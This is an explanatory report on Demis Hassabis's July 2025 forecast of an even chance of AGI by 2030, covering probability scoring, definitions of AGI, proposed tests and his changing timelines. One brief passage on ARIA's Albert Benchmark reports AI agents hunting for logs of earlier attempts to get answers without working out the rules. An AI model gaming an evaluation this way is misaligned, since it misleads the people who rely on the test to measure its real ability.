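# Demis Hassabis's July 2025 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030

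## The forecast Hassabis gave in July 2025

Demis Hassabis is an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he saw about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, without the odd gaps in ability that AI systems had at the time.

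Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games at 17 and later took a doctorate in neuroscience, according to the Y Combinator Startup Podcast's *How to Build the Future* (2026). He started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis steps down from CEO role* recounts, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he spoke to Fridman, but gave up that job in August 2026 and became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from him and Hassabis. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic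 Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery firm.

### What he said

The interview is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#475* (2025), released on 23 July 2025. The forecast takes up a few seconds of a conversation that lasts more than two hours and also covers protein folding, video games and nuclear fusion. The wording here follows the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, which a human typed and which carries a warning about possible errors. The transcript's times refer to the video, and those in the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode page are six to seven minutes later.

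At 52:07, Fridman told Hassabis that "you've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030" and asked how anyone would know it had arrived. Hassabis first restated the estimate as a probability: "My estimate is sort of 50% chance by in the next five years." He then gave a date, "so by 2030 let's say," and added that he thought there was a good chance it would happen.

Fridman's version is a flat prediction, whereas Hassabis gave a 50% chance. The difference matters because the flat version is easier to repeat. It was also a loose account of what Hassabis had said before. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reports that at Google's developer conference two months earlier, an interviewer asked him whether AGI would come before or after 2030, and he chose just after. That answer fits well with a 50% chance by about 2030 but poorly with "we'll have AGI by 2030".

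The forecast's deadline is ambiguous. Five years from the episode's release is 23 July 2030. "By 2030" strictly means before 1 January 2030, less than four and a half years after the interview, but it can also mean by the end of 2030, nearly five and a half years after. If AGI first appeared in October 2030, it would meet the deadline only on the last reading.

Metaculus is a website where members put probabilities on future events. Its *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates instead of relative ones, because a reader ten years later may struggle to tell when "in the next 100 years" began. "In the next five years" has the same problem, though here the release date makes it fairly easy to work out which years are meant.

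The question of who would judge the forecast is harder to settle. Hassabis did describe tests, one of which was to give the system to a few hundred leading experts for a month or two and see whether they could find an obvious flaw. He didn't say who would pick the experts, how many would have to agree, or what makes a flaw obvious. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a useful check, credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is to ask whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. A clairvoyant who could see every AI system of 2030 in full detail might still not know whether this forecast had come true. The test period makes the date even less clear, since a system finished in November 2030 could not complete a two-month test by the end of the year.

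Much simpler forecasts have had this problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and the two needed an arbiter. The phrase "all the cognitive abilities of the human mind" is much more open to dispute than "restaurant".

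### What a 50% forecast commits him to

Even if someone settles all of that and an agreed judge rules in 2030, the ruling can't show that Hassabis was wrong, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

Such forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, and only a forecast of exactly 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters (2025)* defines the score as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For Hassabis p is 0.5, so the score is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if AGI comes by 2030 and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives 0.25 as the baseline for someone who answers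 50% to every question without looking at it.

The forecast is still informative. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. If Hassabis had privately believed 70%, he could have expected a score of 0.21 by saying so, which is better than the certain 0.25 he gets from saying 50%. If we take the forecast as sincere, he would accept either side of an even-money bet, and he clearly disagrees with anyone who says 5% or 95%. An even chance within five years is a strong claim about a technology that nobody has ever built.

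A record of many forecasts could count against Hassabis. Forecasters call someone well calibrated if the events that person gave about a 50% chance happened about half the time. Checking this takes many such forecasts, and the arrival of AGI is a single event.

The forecast also gives no probabilities for the years before or after 2030. The simplest way to estimate them is to assume that, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance, h, of arriving in each following year. The probability of no AGI within five years is then (1 − h)⁵, and setting this equal to 0.5 gives h ≈ 0.13, or about 13% a year. Under this assumption, the probability of no AGI halves again over the next five years, to 25%, so the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 75% by mid-2035.

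Under the model, the vague date also makes little difference to the probability, though it might matter to someone judging the forecast. A 50% chance by July 2030 corresponds to 46% by the start of that year and 53% by the end. That seven-point difference is well within the imprecision implied by "sort of".

Hassabis gave no yearly figures, and he may not think the chance is the same every year. Someone who expects AI systems to improve steadily until they cross a threshold would assign a low chance to the first years and a higher one to the later years. The table compares the constant model with an invented alternative in which the yearly chance rises from 2% to 6%, 12%, 18% and finally 25%.

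| Chance of AGI by the middle of | Constant yearly chance | Rising yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13% | 2% |
| 2027 | 24% | 8% |
| 2028 | 34% | 19% |
| 2029 | 43% | 34% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |

Both columns fit what Hassabis told Fridman, but they differ in how much a delay should change the forecast. If AGI has not arrived by mid-2027, the chance that it arrives by mid-2030 is 34% under the constant model and 46% under the rising one. Under the rising model, two years without AGI are roughly what one should have expected, so they give little reason to move the date.

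### The second "50/50"

Nearly twelve minutes after the forecast, at 1:04:17, Hassabis answered a question from Fridman about whether AI progress might hit a wall. He said that nobody at his laboratory knew, and that it was "kind of 50/50 whether new things are needed" or whether scaling would be enough. Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power and data with existing methods. By new things he meant advances on the level of the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that modern language models use. A little earlier he had described the same question as whether AGI needs "one or two more big breakthroughs" or only a long run of small improvements.

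He said DeepMind was pushing both scaling and new ideas as hard as it could, with "maybe about half our resources" on the new ideas. That share is not a third 50% probability and doesn't confirm the second, because a laboratory can sensibly divide its resources evenly even if its leader thinks one outcome is more likely. In December 2025 he again described an even division of effort between scaling and innovation, and said his bet was that AGI would need both, according to Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, a transcript of Google DeepMind's own podcast.

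Hassabis seems to lean toward the view that AGI needs further breakthroughs. Axios reported him in May 2025 as saying that AGI would probably take a couple more big ones, though the new reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer, might already be part of one. In January 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the question was still open but that, if pushed, he would side with those who think AGI needs one or two more major innovations. He also said, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI either way, and that the only question for him is whether they are the sole component. The even split he gave Fridman therefore seems to be the most favorable to scaling of his statements from those months.

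Put the two July figures together and they constrain each other. Let a be the chance of AGI by 2030 if scaling is enough, and b the chance if AGI needs new ideas. Each case has probability one half, so the overall forecast is

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5,

which simplifies to a + b = 1. If Hassabis thinks that scaling, supposing it suffices, has an 80% chance of getting there by 2030, then he must give the other route 20%. A 60% chance on the first goes with 40% on the second. Hassabis did not draw this inference himself. It also leans hard on two numbers that he introduced with "sort of" and "kind of".

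Still, someone who accepts both of Hassabis's figures can't also think that, if AGI needs a breakthrough, the breakthrough is very unlikely to come by 2030, unless they are nearly certain that scaling, if it is enough, will produce AGI by then. That certainty would be odd, because scaling could be enough and still take until 2040. Anyone who allows for such delays has to see a substantial chance of somebody finding the missing idea, building a large system around it and getting it to work, all within about five years.

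The January lean requires a higher b. If the chance that scaling suffices is only 30%, while a stays at 80% and the overall forecast at 50%, then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7b = 0.5, and b is 37%, up from 20% with the even split. The more likely he thinks it is that AGI needs new ideas, the sooner he must expect them to come, or else he must forecast a later date.

Hassabis did give Fridman a reason to expect more breakthroughs. He estimated that 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI came from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind over the previous decade or so, and he said he would back the same people to make the next one. His argument reflects his pride as their employer, and it bears much more on who will make the next breakthrough than on when.

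### Why he expected progress to continue

Hassabis saw "a lot more room just in the scaling", and he counted three kinds going on at once. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, images and other data. Post-training is the later training that improves the model's abilities and shapes how it behaves. The third is the computing time a finished model spends working out an answer, which Hassabis called the new paradigm of the past year. Such systems do better the longer they run on a problem. With three ways to improve a model, a slowdown in one need not stop overall progress. As evidence, he pointed to DeepMind's own Gemini models, calling the step from version 1.5 to version 2.5 gigantic.

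All this supports the claim that AI systems would keep improving. But Hassabis didn't say how much better they must get to be AGI or how fast they were approaching that level, so his five-year timeline rests more on his judgement than on any trend he laid out.

Fridman then asked about data, since many people feared that developers would run out of good human writing to train on. Hassabis was "not very worried", because he thought developers had enough real data to build simulations and other generators that could produce more, provided the artificial data resembled the real data closely enough. He in effect qualified this later in the interview, when he said that coding and mathematics had turned out easier for AI than people expected, partly because developers can generate practice material in those fields and verify that it is correct. Nobody can verify a new theory of physics or a novel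 that way, so his answer about data is most convincing in the fields where AI was already strong. In January he conceded to Kantrowitz that there was "some truth" in the worry, but maintained that developers could still get more out of existing designs and data.

His last reason was that he did not see demand for computing power slowing down. Training the largest models takes many chips, often in one place, because the links between data centres limit how well distant chips can work together. Billions of people were using products with AI in them, and every answer uses computing time. Models that reason at length before answering use even more. He argued that better systems would be more useful and would increase demand further.

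The demand has come. By August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis were reporting more than 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app alone. Paying customers give companies a reason to build data centres, but serving them also takes up chips. Hassabis told Fridman that training might end up as the smaller part of the computing AI requires.

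## What he counts as AGI and what he said was missing

Hassabis told Fridman that his definition of AGI is "quite a high bar and always has been". It requires the full, consistent range of human cognitive abilities as well as the ability to invent things.

Hassabis's requirement of consistency rules out what he calls jagged intelligence, or being very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. The best models of 2026 still look uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. The two scores don't share a human baseline, so the gap is only suggestive, though most office workers would find ordinary computer tasks far easier than research-level mathematics.

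He takes the brain as his standard because he considers it general. He described brains as "pretty much general Turing machines". A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a general one can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. He also pointed to modern civilisation, which people built with the same minds they had long before anyone did physics or wrote software.

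But no single brain built civilisation, so "all the cognitive abilities of the human mind" could mean either what a typical adult can do or the best that any human has managed in each field. Hassabis's examples are Einstein and the mathematician Terence Tao, so he seems to mean the best. By that standard, which no person meets, a system could beat every human at most kinds of thinking and still not be AGI.

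### Other definitions from DeepMind

In April 2025, three months before the interview, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper is about "Exceptional AGI", a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One skilled adult in a hundred reaches that level on any given task, and hardly any physicist in the top 1% has produced a theory like relativity. Because the definition requires only "a wide range" of tasks, a system could meet it and still have weak spots that Hassabis's consistency requirement would not allow.

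Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, distinguishes Minimal AGI from Full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's Full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after Minimal AGI.

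Legg gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, The Decoder reports. Any system that met Hassabis's standard would also be a Minimal AGI, so Minimal AGI must be at least as likely by any given date. Legg's earlier date therefore does not show that he is more optimistic than Hassabis, who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030.

Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition. Their claim is defensible if AGI means Minimal AGI. A month later, Hassabis still put AGI in the future, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

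### Mass testing, expert scrutiny and a new game

Hassabis's first suggestion to Fridman was a "brute force" test, in which the system attempts tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Passing would be good evidence that the system is consistent, because any serious weakness would have to lie outside those tasks.

The result would depend on the quality of the tasks. A Yale-led team of physicists reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on six widely used physics tests and found that only 12 were physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, but scores rose as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. A battery of tens of thousands of tasks would surely contain many flawed ones, which a system would fail even if it answered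 correctly every time.

A high score can mislead too, because developers can train on the tasks or on close copies. Scores also depend on the software used to run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone judging Hassabis's test would have to decide which setup counts as the system being tested.

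The panel of top experts would look for weaknesses that the people who wrote the tasks didn't think of. A month or two of use would also expose faults that short tasks can't, such as forgetting last week's work or failing to learn from a correction. Passing would show that the system has no flaw that capable people find quickly, but it would not rule out rare failures or ones that nobody thought to provoke.

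Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's achievements for granted and focus on one small fault, even though humans have obvious faults too. One remedy would be to have the same experts examine a team of human specialists and compare the two lists of flaws. Fridman instead wanted a positive sign like "Move 37", the surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis agreed to look for such "lighthouse moments" but kept the broad tests to check for consistency.

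One such moment would be a system inventing a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go. He had asked the same thing six months earlier in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025): "could a system invent Go?" Programs can already invent games. Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented a board game called Yavalath in 2007, and a publisher went on to sell it. Showing that a game is as deep as Go is harder, because players needed centuries to discover how deep Go is. A developer could also have a system generate 10,000 games and pick out the good one by hand, but then a human would have supplied the judgement that the test is meant to detect.

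Hassabis said a system should probably manage several of these feats in different domains, which would make a lucky pass less likely.

### The Einstein test

His test for physics is to give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it can come up with special and general relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and 1915. The advantage over asking for new physics is that judges already know the right answer and know that someone could reach it from the evidence of the time. A clean pass would be strong evidence that a system can form a new theory, but it would be only one success, in a science with unusually compact laws.

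In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis moved the cut-off to 1911 and asked only for general relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* feature. This version is easier because by 1911 Einstein had published both special relativity and the 1907 idea from which he built the general theory, that someone in a sealed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A system limited to what was in print by 1911 would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations.

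Nobody can run the test on an ordinary model, because its training data already includes many accounts of relativity. Disguising the question doesn't help much, as an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows. In each of 60 trials, a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two accounts of the same evidence was the reinterpretation, for example Einstein's or Hendrik Lorentz's older aether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. But it was right in all 12 disguised trials on relativity, because the formula 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called.

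Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents such models for Polish, lists two of the larger projects. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1913. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, talkie, with the report *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, according to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026). Its cut-off is too late for the Einstein test, but its developers also had trouble keeping later knowledge out. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives misdate documents and digitisation introduces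 further errors.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. A model that correctly recalls events from after its cut-off has probably seen later text. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments before training, can also leak later information. If developers build it from modern text, it may store a later technical term as a single fragment, and the model then starts training with an entry for a word that nobody had coined by its cut-off.

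The independent researcher Michael Hla has made the most direct attempt. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's sealed-box thought experiment about a person in a lift. According to Zhang, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics texts.

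We can infer little from this failure about the best systems of 2026. Developers train those on many trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before 1900, so any model trained only on text from before the cut-off will be much weaker. A success would also have needed careful interpretation, because the lift was a very large hint.

Researchers have proposed ways around the shortage of old text. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs in general, which would at least reduce the dependence on one famous case. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest using artificial worlds with hidden laws that no existing text describes. ARIA (2026), the British research-funding agency, has tried something like this with its Albert Benchmark, but some agents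 looked for logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so answers can leak even when the world is invented.

Shalyt and colleagues also point out that a system could pass such tests and still find nothing new in real physics because the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test.

### The abilities he said were missing

Invention was the gap Hassabis stressed most. "Picking the right question is the hardest part of science," he told Fridman, and he thought it was harder to come up with a really good conjecture (a new, unproved statement worth investigating) than to solve one. He said current systems clearly could not produce a conjecture that Tao would recognise as a deep question, and that nobody was quite sure what mechanism would let them.

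He did say what makes a hypothesis good. It should be falsifiable with the technology available, and it should split the space of possible explanations in two, so that scientists learn something useful whether it turns out true or false. Information theory makes the second condition precise. If a hypothesis has probability p of being true, finding out whether it is true yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

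bits of information. This is largest, at exactly 1 bit, when p is one half. Testing something that is already 99% certain yields about 0.08 bits. Twenty perfect splits would be enough to pick out one explanation from about a million.

The formula doesn't determine which questions matter or which explanations to consider. Hassabis calls the ability to choose them taste or judgement, and he thinks it separates great scientists from good ones. Shalyt and colleagues suggest why AI systems might lack it. They argue that new ideas are easy to generate, and that the hard part is estimating how much each would yield for the effort. Top researchers do this partly by gut feeling and seldom write down how, so there is little to train a model on.

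He connected this to vague instructions, such as a request to invent a game as good as Go. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, had found faster ways to multiply matrices, a precisely stated goal. Hassabis thought a request such as "make a better version of yourself" would be too unconstrained for it, because the system would be unable to narrow the request to a tractable problem.

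The last missing ability he described to Fridman was making big conceptual leaps. He said existing systems could do "hill climbing", or improve a known design in small steps. But he doubted that one of them could have come up with the transformer in 2017, and said nobody had a system that had unequivocally shown leaps of that size. His colleague Tom Zahavy goes further in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), arguing that language models can find patterns in data and deduce consequences from premises, but are structurally incapable of the jump to new premises that Einstein made when data were scarce. Hassabis has not made that claim, which would be hard to reconcile with his roughly even odds that scaling is enough.

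In January 2025 he also told Kantrowitz that models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory. He has since added continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends.

### What AI did in 2026

Hassabis told Fridman that AI might "eventually" solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million award. Less than fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. AGI Society notes that an unreleased OpenAI model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then helped formalise and verify it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI.

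These results are remarkable, and they came much sooner than "eventually" suggests. But they belong to the half of the work that Hassabis called easier, because humans chose both questions and said what would count as an answer. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute set the terms of the Navier–Stokes prize in 2000.

Some of the year's other mathematical work comes closer to invention. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Zhang reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it drew on ideas already in the literature. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians had to work backwards to understand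 it. The models showed originality in finding the answers, but people had again posed the questions.

There is less evidence on posing conjectures, though it goes back decades. Shalyt and colleagues mention Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, which generates conjectured formulas in number theory. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof of one of Graffiti's conjectures in 1988, so it is too strong to say that machines can't produce a conjecture worth an expert's time. But these programs search for relations among quantities that people selected, and none has opened up a new field. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI that had discovered a new physical principle or mathematical framework. The autumn's proofs answer old questions and don't obviously change that.

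None of this settles the transformer question of whether AI can make a big leap in AI research itself. One test would be to ask a model for a training method as good as one that humans invented recently. The human method would have to be newer than anything in the model's training data, because otherwise the model could simply repeat it. The Einstein test has the same leakage problem, though here the time scale is months.

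### Can the gaps close by 2030?

One critic of Hassabis's forecasts finds the list of gaps hard to reconcile with a date only a few years off. Researchers have worked on several of these problems for decades, with papers on hierarchical planning from the early 1990s. Hassabis doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. The critic suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, and expects that doing so would lead most people to later dates for AGI.

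If AGI needs five advances, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of getting all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the overall chance to be 50%, each advance would need about an 87% chance.

The best reply is that the advances are not independent. One better method, or a larger model, might improve memory, planning and consistency together, and if scaling turns out to be enough, nobody has to solve them separately. If the five advances were perfectly correlated, the overall chance would be 80%. How long a problem has been open is also a poor guide to how much longer it will stay open once the tools change, as the Riemann hypothesis has just shown.

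Recent forecasts partly support the reply. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most forecasters, including experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he concludes that even he underestimated the pace. But if Hassabis's five years stretched in the same proportion as the company leaders' six months, they would become five to 15 years, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds over so long a period.

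The reply is much more convincing about memory and planning than about invention. Developers can measure whether a model remembers last week's work and train it until it does. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a question is worth asking, so it is hard to say how far the models of 2026 fall short on invention.

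## How his dates have moved since 2015

In 2015, Hassabis put AGI many decades away. From January 2025 to May 2026, nearly every forecast he gave included 2030 or bordered on it. In October 2026, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029 at the latest.

### "Many decades away"

At a news conference in 2015, Hassabis said "We're many, many decades away" from any technology "that we need to worry about", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. This often-repeated remark is about danger, so it implies a late date for AGI only if he thought AGI would be worth worrying about, which he probably did.

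He forecast AGI more directly in a lecture at the British Museum on 4 November that year. Bell (2015) quotes him in *Will smart machines out-create us?* as saying that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away" and that the debate about it should start anyway. "Many decades" can hardly mean fewer than three, so his forecast put AGI in about 2045 at the earliest.

Yet in the same year he told WIRED of a "20-year roadmap". The roadmap ends in 2030 if counted from DeepMind's founding in 2010, or in 2035 if counted from 2015. People often make such plans without being sure they will finish on time, but a gap of at least ten years between the plan and the public forecast is still significant.

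The audience may explain some of it, because Hassabis had good reason to sound calming. He was lecturing to people in television, and he told them that most of their jobs were "safe for a long time". When someone asked about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race, he replied that such science-fiction scenarios were many decades off.

His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman suggested another explanation in December 2016, when he told a London conference that "20 years out or decades" away meant "so far out, we can't really measure it". If Hassabis used the phrases that loosely, neither of his 2015 figures was much of a forecast.

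Suleyman's remark is easy to mistake for one by Hassabis because Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016) wrongly calls Suleyman the chief executive. The *Guardian* also described AGI as "many decades off" in 2016, but those are the journalist's words.

### The statements since 2023

By May 2023 Hassabis had stopped talking about decades. In *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, Bove (2023) quotes him saying at a conference that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove takes this to mean human-level AI. But Hassabis had started his answer with "very capable, very general systems", so he may have meant that those were a few years away and that AGI could come within a decade.

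Several of the 2025 figures are available mainly as reporters' summaries. Denzer, in *Google Deepmind CEO believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will emerge*, relays CNBC's account of a March briefing in London, where Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, quotes him giving the same range. He also told Perrigo that an earlier arrival would not surprise him. TIME published that interview on 27 April but photographed him in London on 18 March, so the interview and the briefing may have taken place at about the same time. In September he gave the same range at the All-In Summit, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*.

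At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by it. He answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

He gave another forecast in an April interview with the investor Harry Stebbings. Two transcripts, one from Versolexis and one titled *Demis Hassabis*, give the same wording.

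In May he spoke at Stanford with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. In the automated transcript published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis expects AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which must mean 2030. Stanford posted the talk on 18 June, so some accounts date it to June. One of them, the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), also misquotes him as saying "three to five years" with a margin of one year.

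*AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026) summarises an Axios interview from the same month. Table entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Date | What he said | About | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "many, many decades away" | technology "we need to worry about" | 2045 or later | TweakTown |
| 2015 | "20-year roadmap" | DeepMind's plans | 2030 or 2035 | WIRED |
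| Nov 2015 | "many decades away" | human-level general AI | 2045 or later | Bell |
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | very general or human-level AI | by 2033 | Bove |
| Jan 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | AGI | 2028 to early 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| Mar 2025 | five to ten years | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Denzer |
| Apr 2025 | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Perrigo |
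| May 2025 | just after 2030 | AGI | soon after 2030 | Axios |
| Jun 2025 | maybe a 50% chance in five to ten years | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | WIRED |
| Jul 2025 | "sort of 50%" within five years | AGI | even chance by 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Sep 2025 | five to ten years | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Windows Central |
| Jan 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline" | AGI | even chance by the end of the decade | World Economic Forum |
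| Apr 2026 | "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | AGI | by April 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | AGI | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 or sooner | AGI | about 2030 | *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* |
| Jul 2026 | "only a few short years away" | AGI | no definite year | his own essay |
| Oct 2026 | two to three years | AGI | late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

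*Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, an AI Corner newsletter about his mid-2026 Semafor interview, gives a range that includes both the May and the October forecasts.

澎湃新闻 describes the October forecast as his most urgent yet, which is right in terms of the years remaining. In calendar terms, he has returned to roughly the dates he gave Kantrowitz 21 months earlier, in January 2025. That range ran from January 2028 to January 2030, and the October range lies entirely inside it.

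The middle of his range also moved from early 2029 to late 2032 between January and March 2025, and neither Denzer nor Perrigo reports a reason. A change that large in two months looks much more like imprecise wording than a change of mind, so a small difference between any two rows means very little.

### June and July 2025

The June statement is the hardest to reconcile with what Hassabis told Fridman the following month. In June he said there was maybe a 50% chance of AGI "in five to ten years". If he meant 50% by the end of the ten years, a constant yearly chance would imply about a 29% chance within five years (1 − √0.5). On this reading, his estimate for the first five years rose from about 29% to 50% within weeks, and he didn't tell Fridman that anything had changed.

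He may instead have meant that the chance of AGI would reach 50% somewhere between five and ten years out. If that took five years, his statement matches the July forecast exactly. If it took seven and a half, the chance within five years was about 37%, or 13 points lower than in July. That is a small difference given that he hedged with "maybe" and "sort of".

The most literal reading of the words is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after year five but before year ten. A constant yearly chance can't produce this. If s is the probability of no AGI in the first five years, then s² is the probability of none in ten, and the chance of arrival in between is s − s², which is never more than 25%. A steeply rising yearly chance could produce it, but adding July's 50% for the first five years would make AGI certain within ten years, which Hassabis has never suggested.

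His other statements fit a 50% chance of AGI by a date near the start of the June range. In May 2025 he chose a date just after 2030. Minton Beddoes recalled that he had forecast a 50% chance by the end of the decade in a conversation in Paris in February 2025, so the July estimate was probably not new. He returned to "five to ten years" in September, two months after the Fridman interview, which suggests that he uses the phrase as a rough version of the same view. The June and July statements can both be true, though WIRED's readers could reasonably have inferred a later date than Fridman's listeners.

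### Has his estimate changed since 2010?

In April 2026, Stebbings asked Hassabis whether AGI was closer than he had thought and whether his view had changed over time. "Not really," Hassabis said. He recalled that when DeepMind started in 2010, Shane Legg was writing blog posts predicting when AGI would come. The founders extrapolated from growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, and estimated that AGI would take around 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," Hassabis said.

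Legg's blog roughly supports him. At the end of 2011, Legg kept his earlier prediction for human-level AGI, a probability curve that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028. Such a curve reaches 50% between those two years, somewhat before 2030. The founders did expect AGI in the second half of the 2020s or soon after, at a time when few researchers took the idea seriously.

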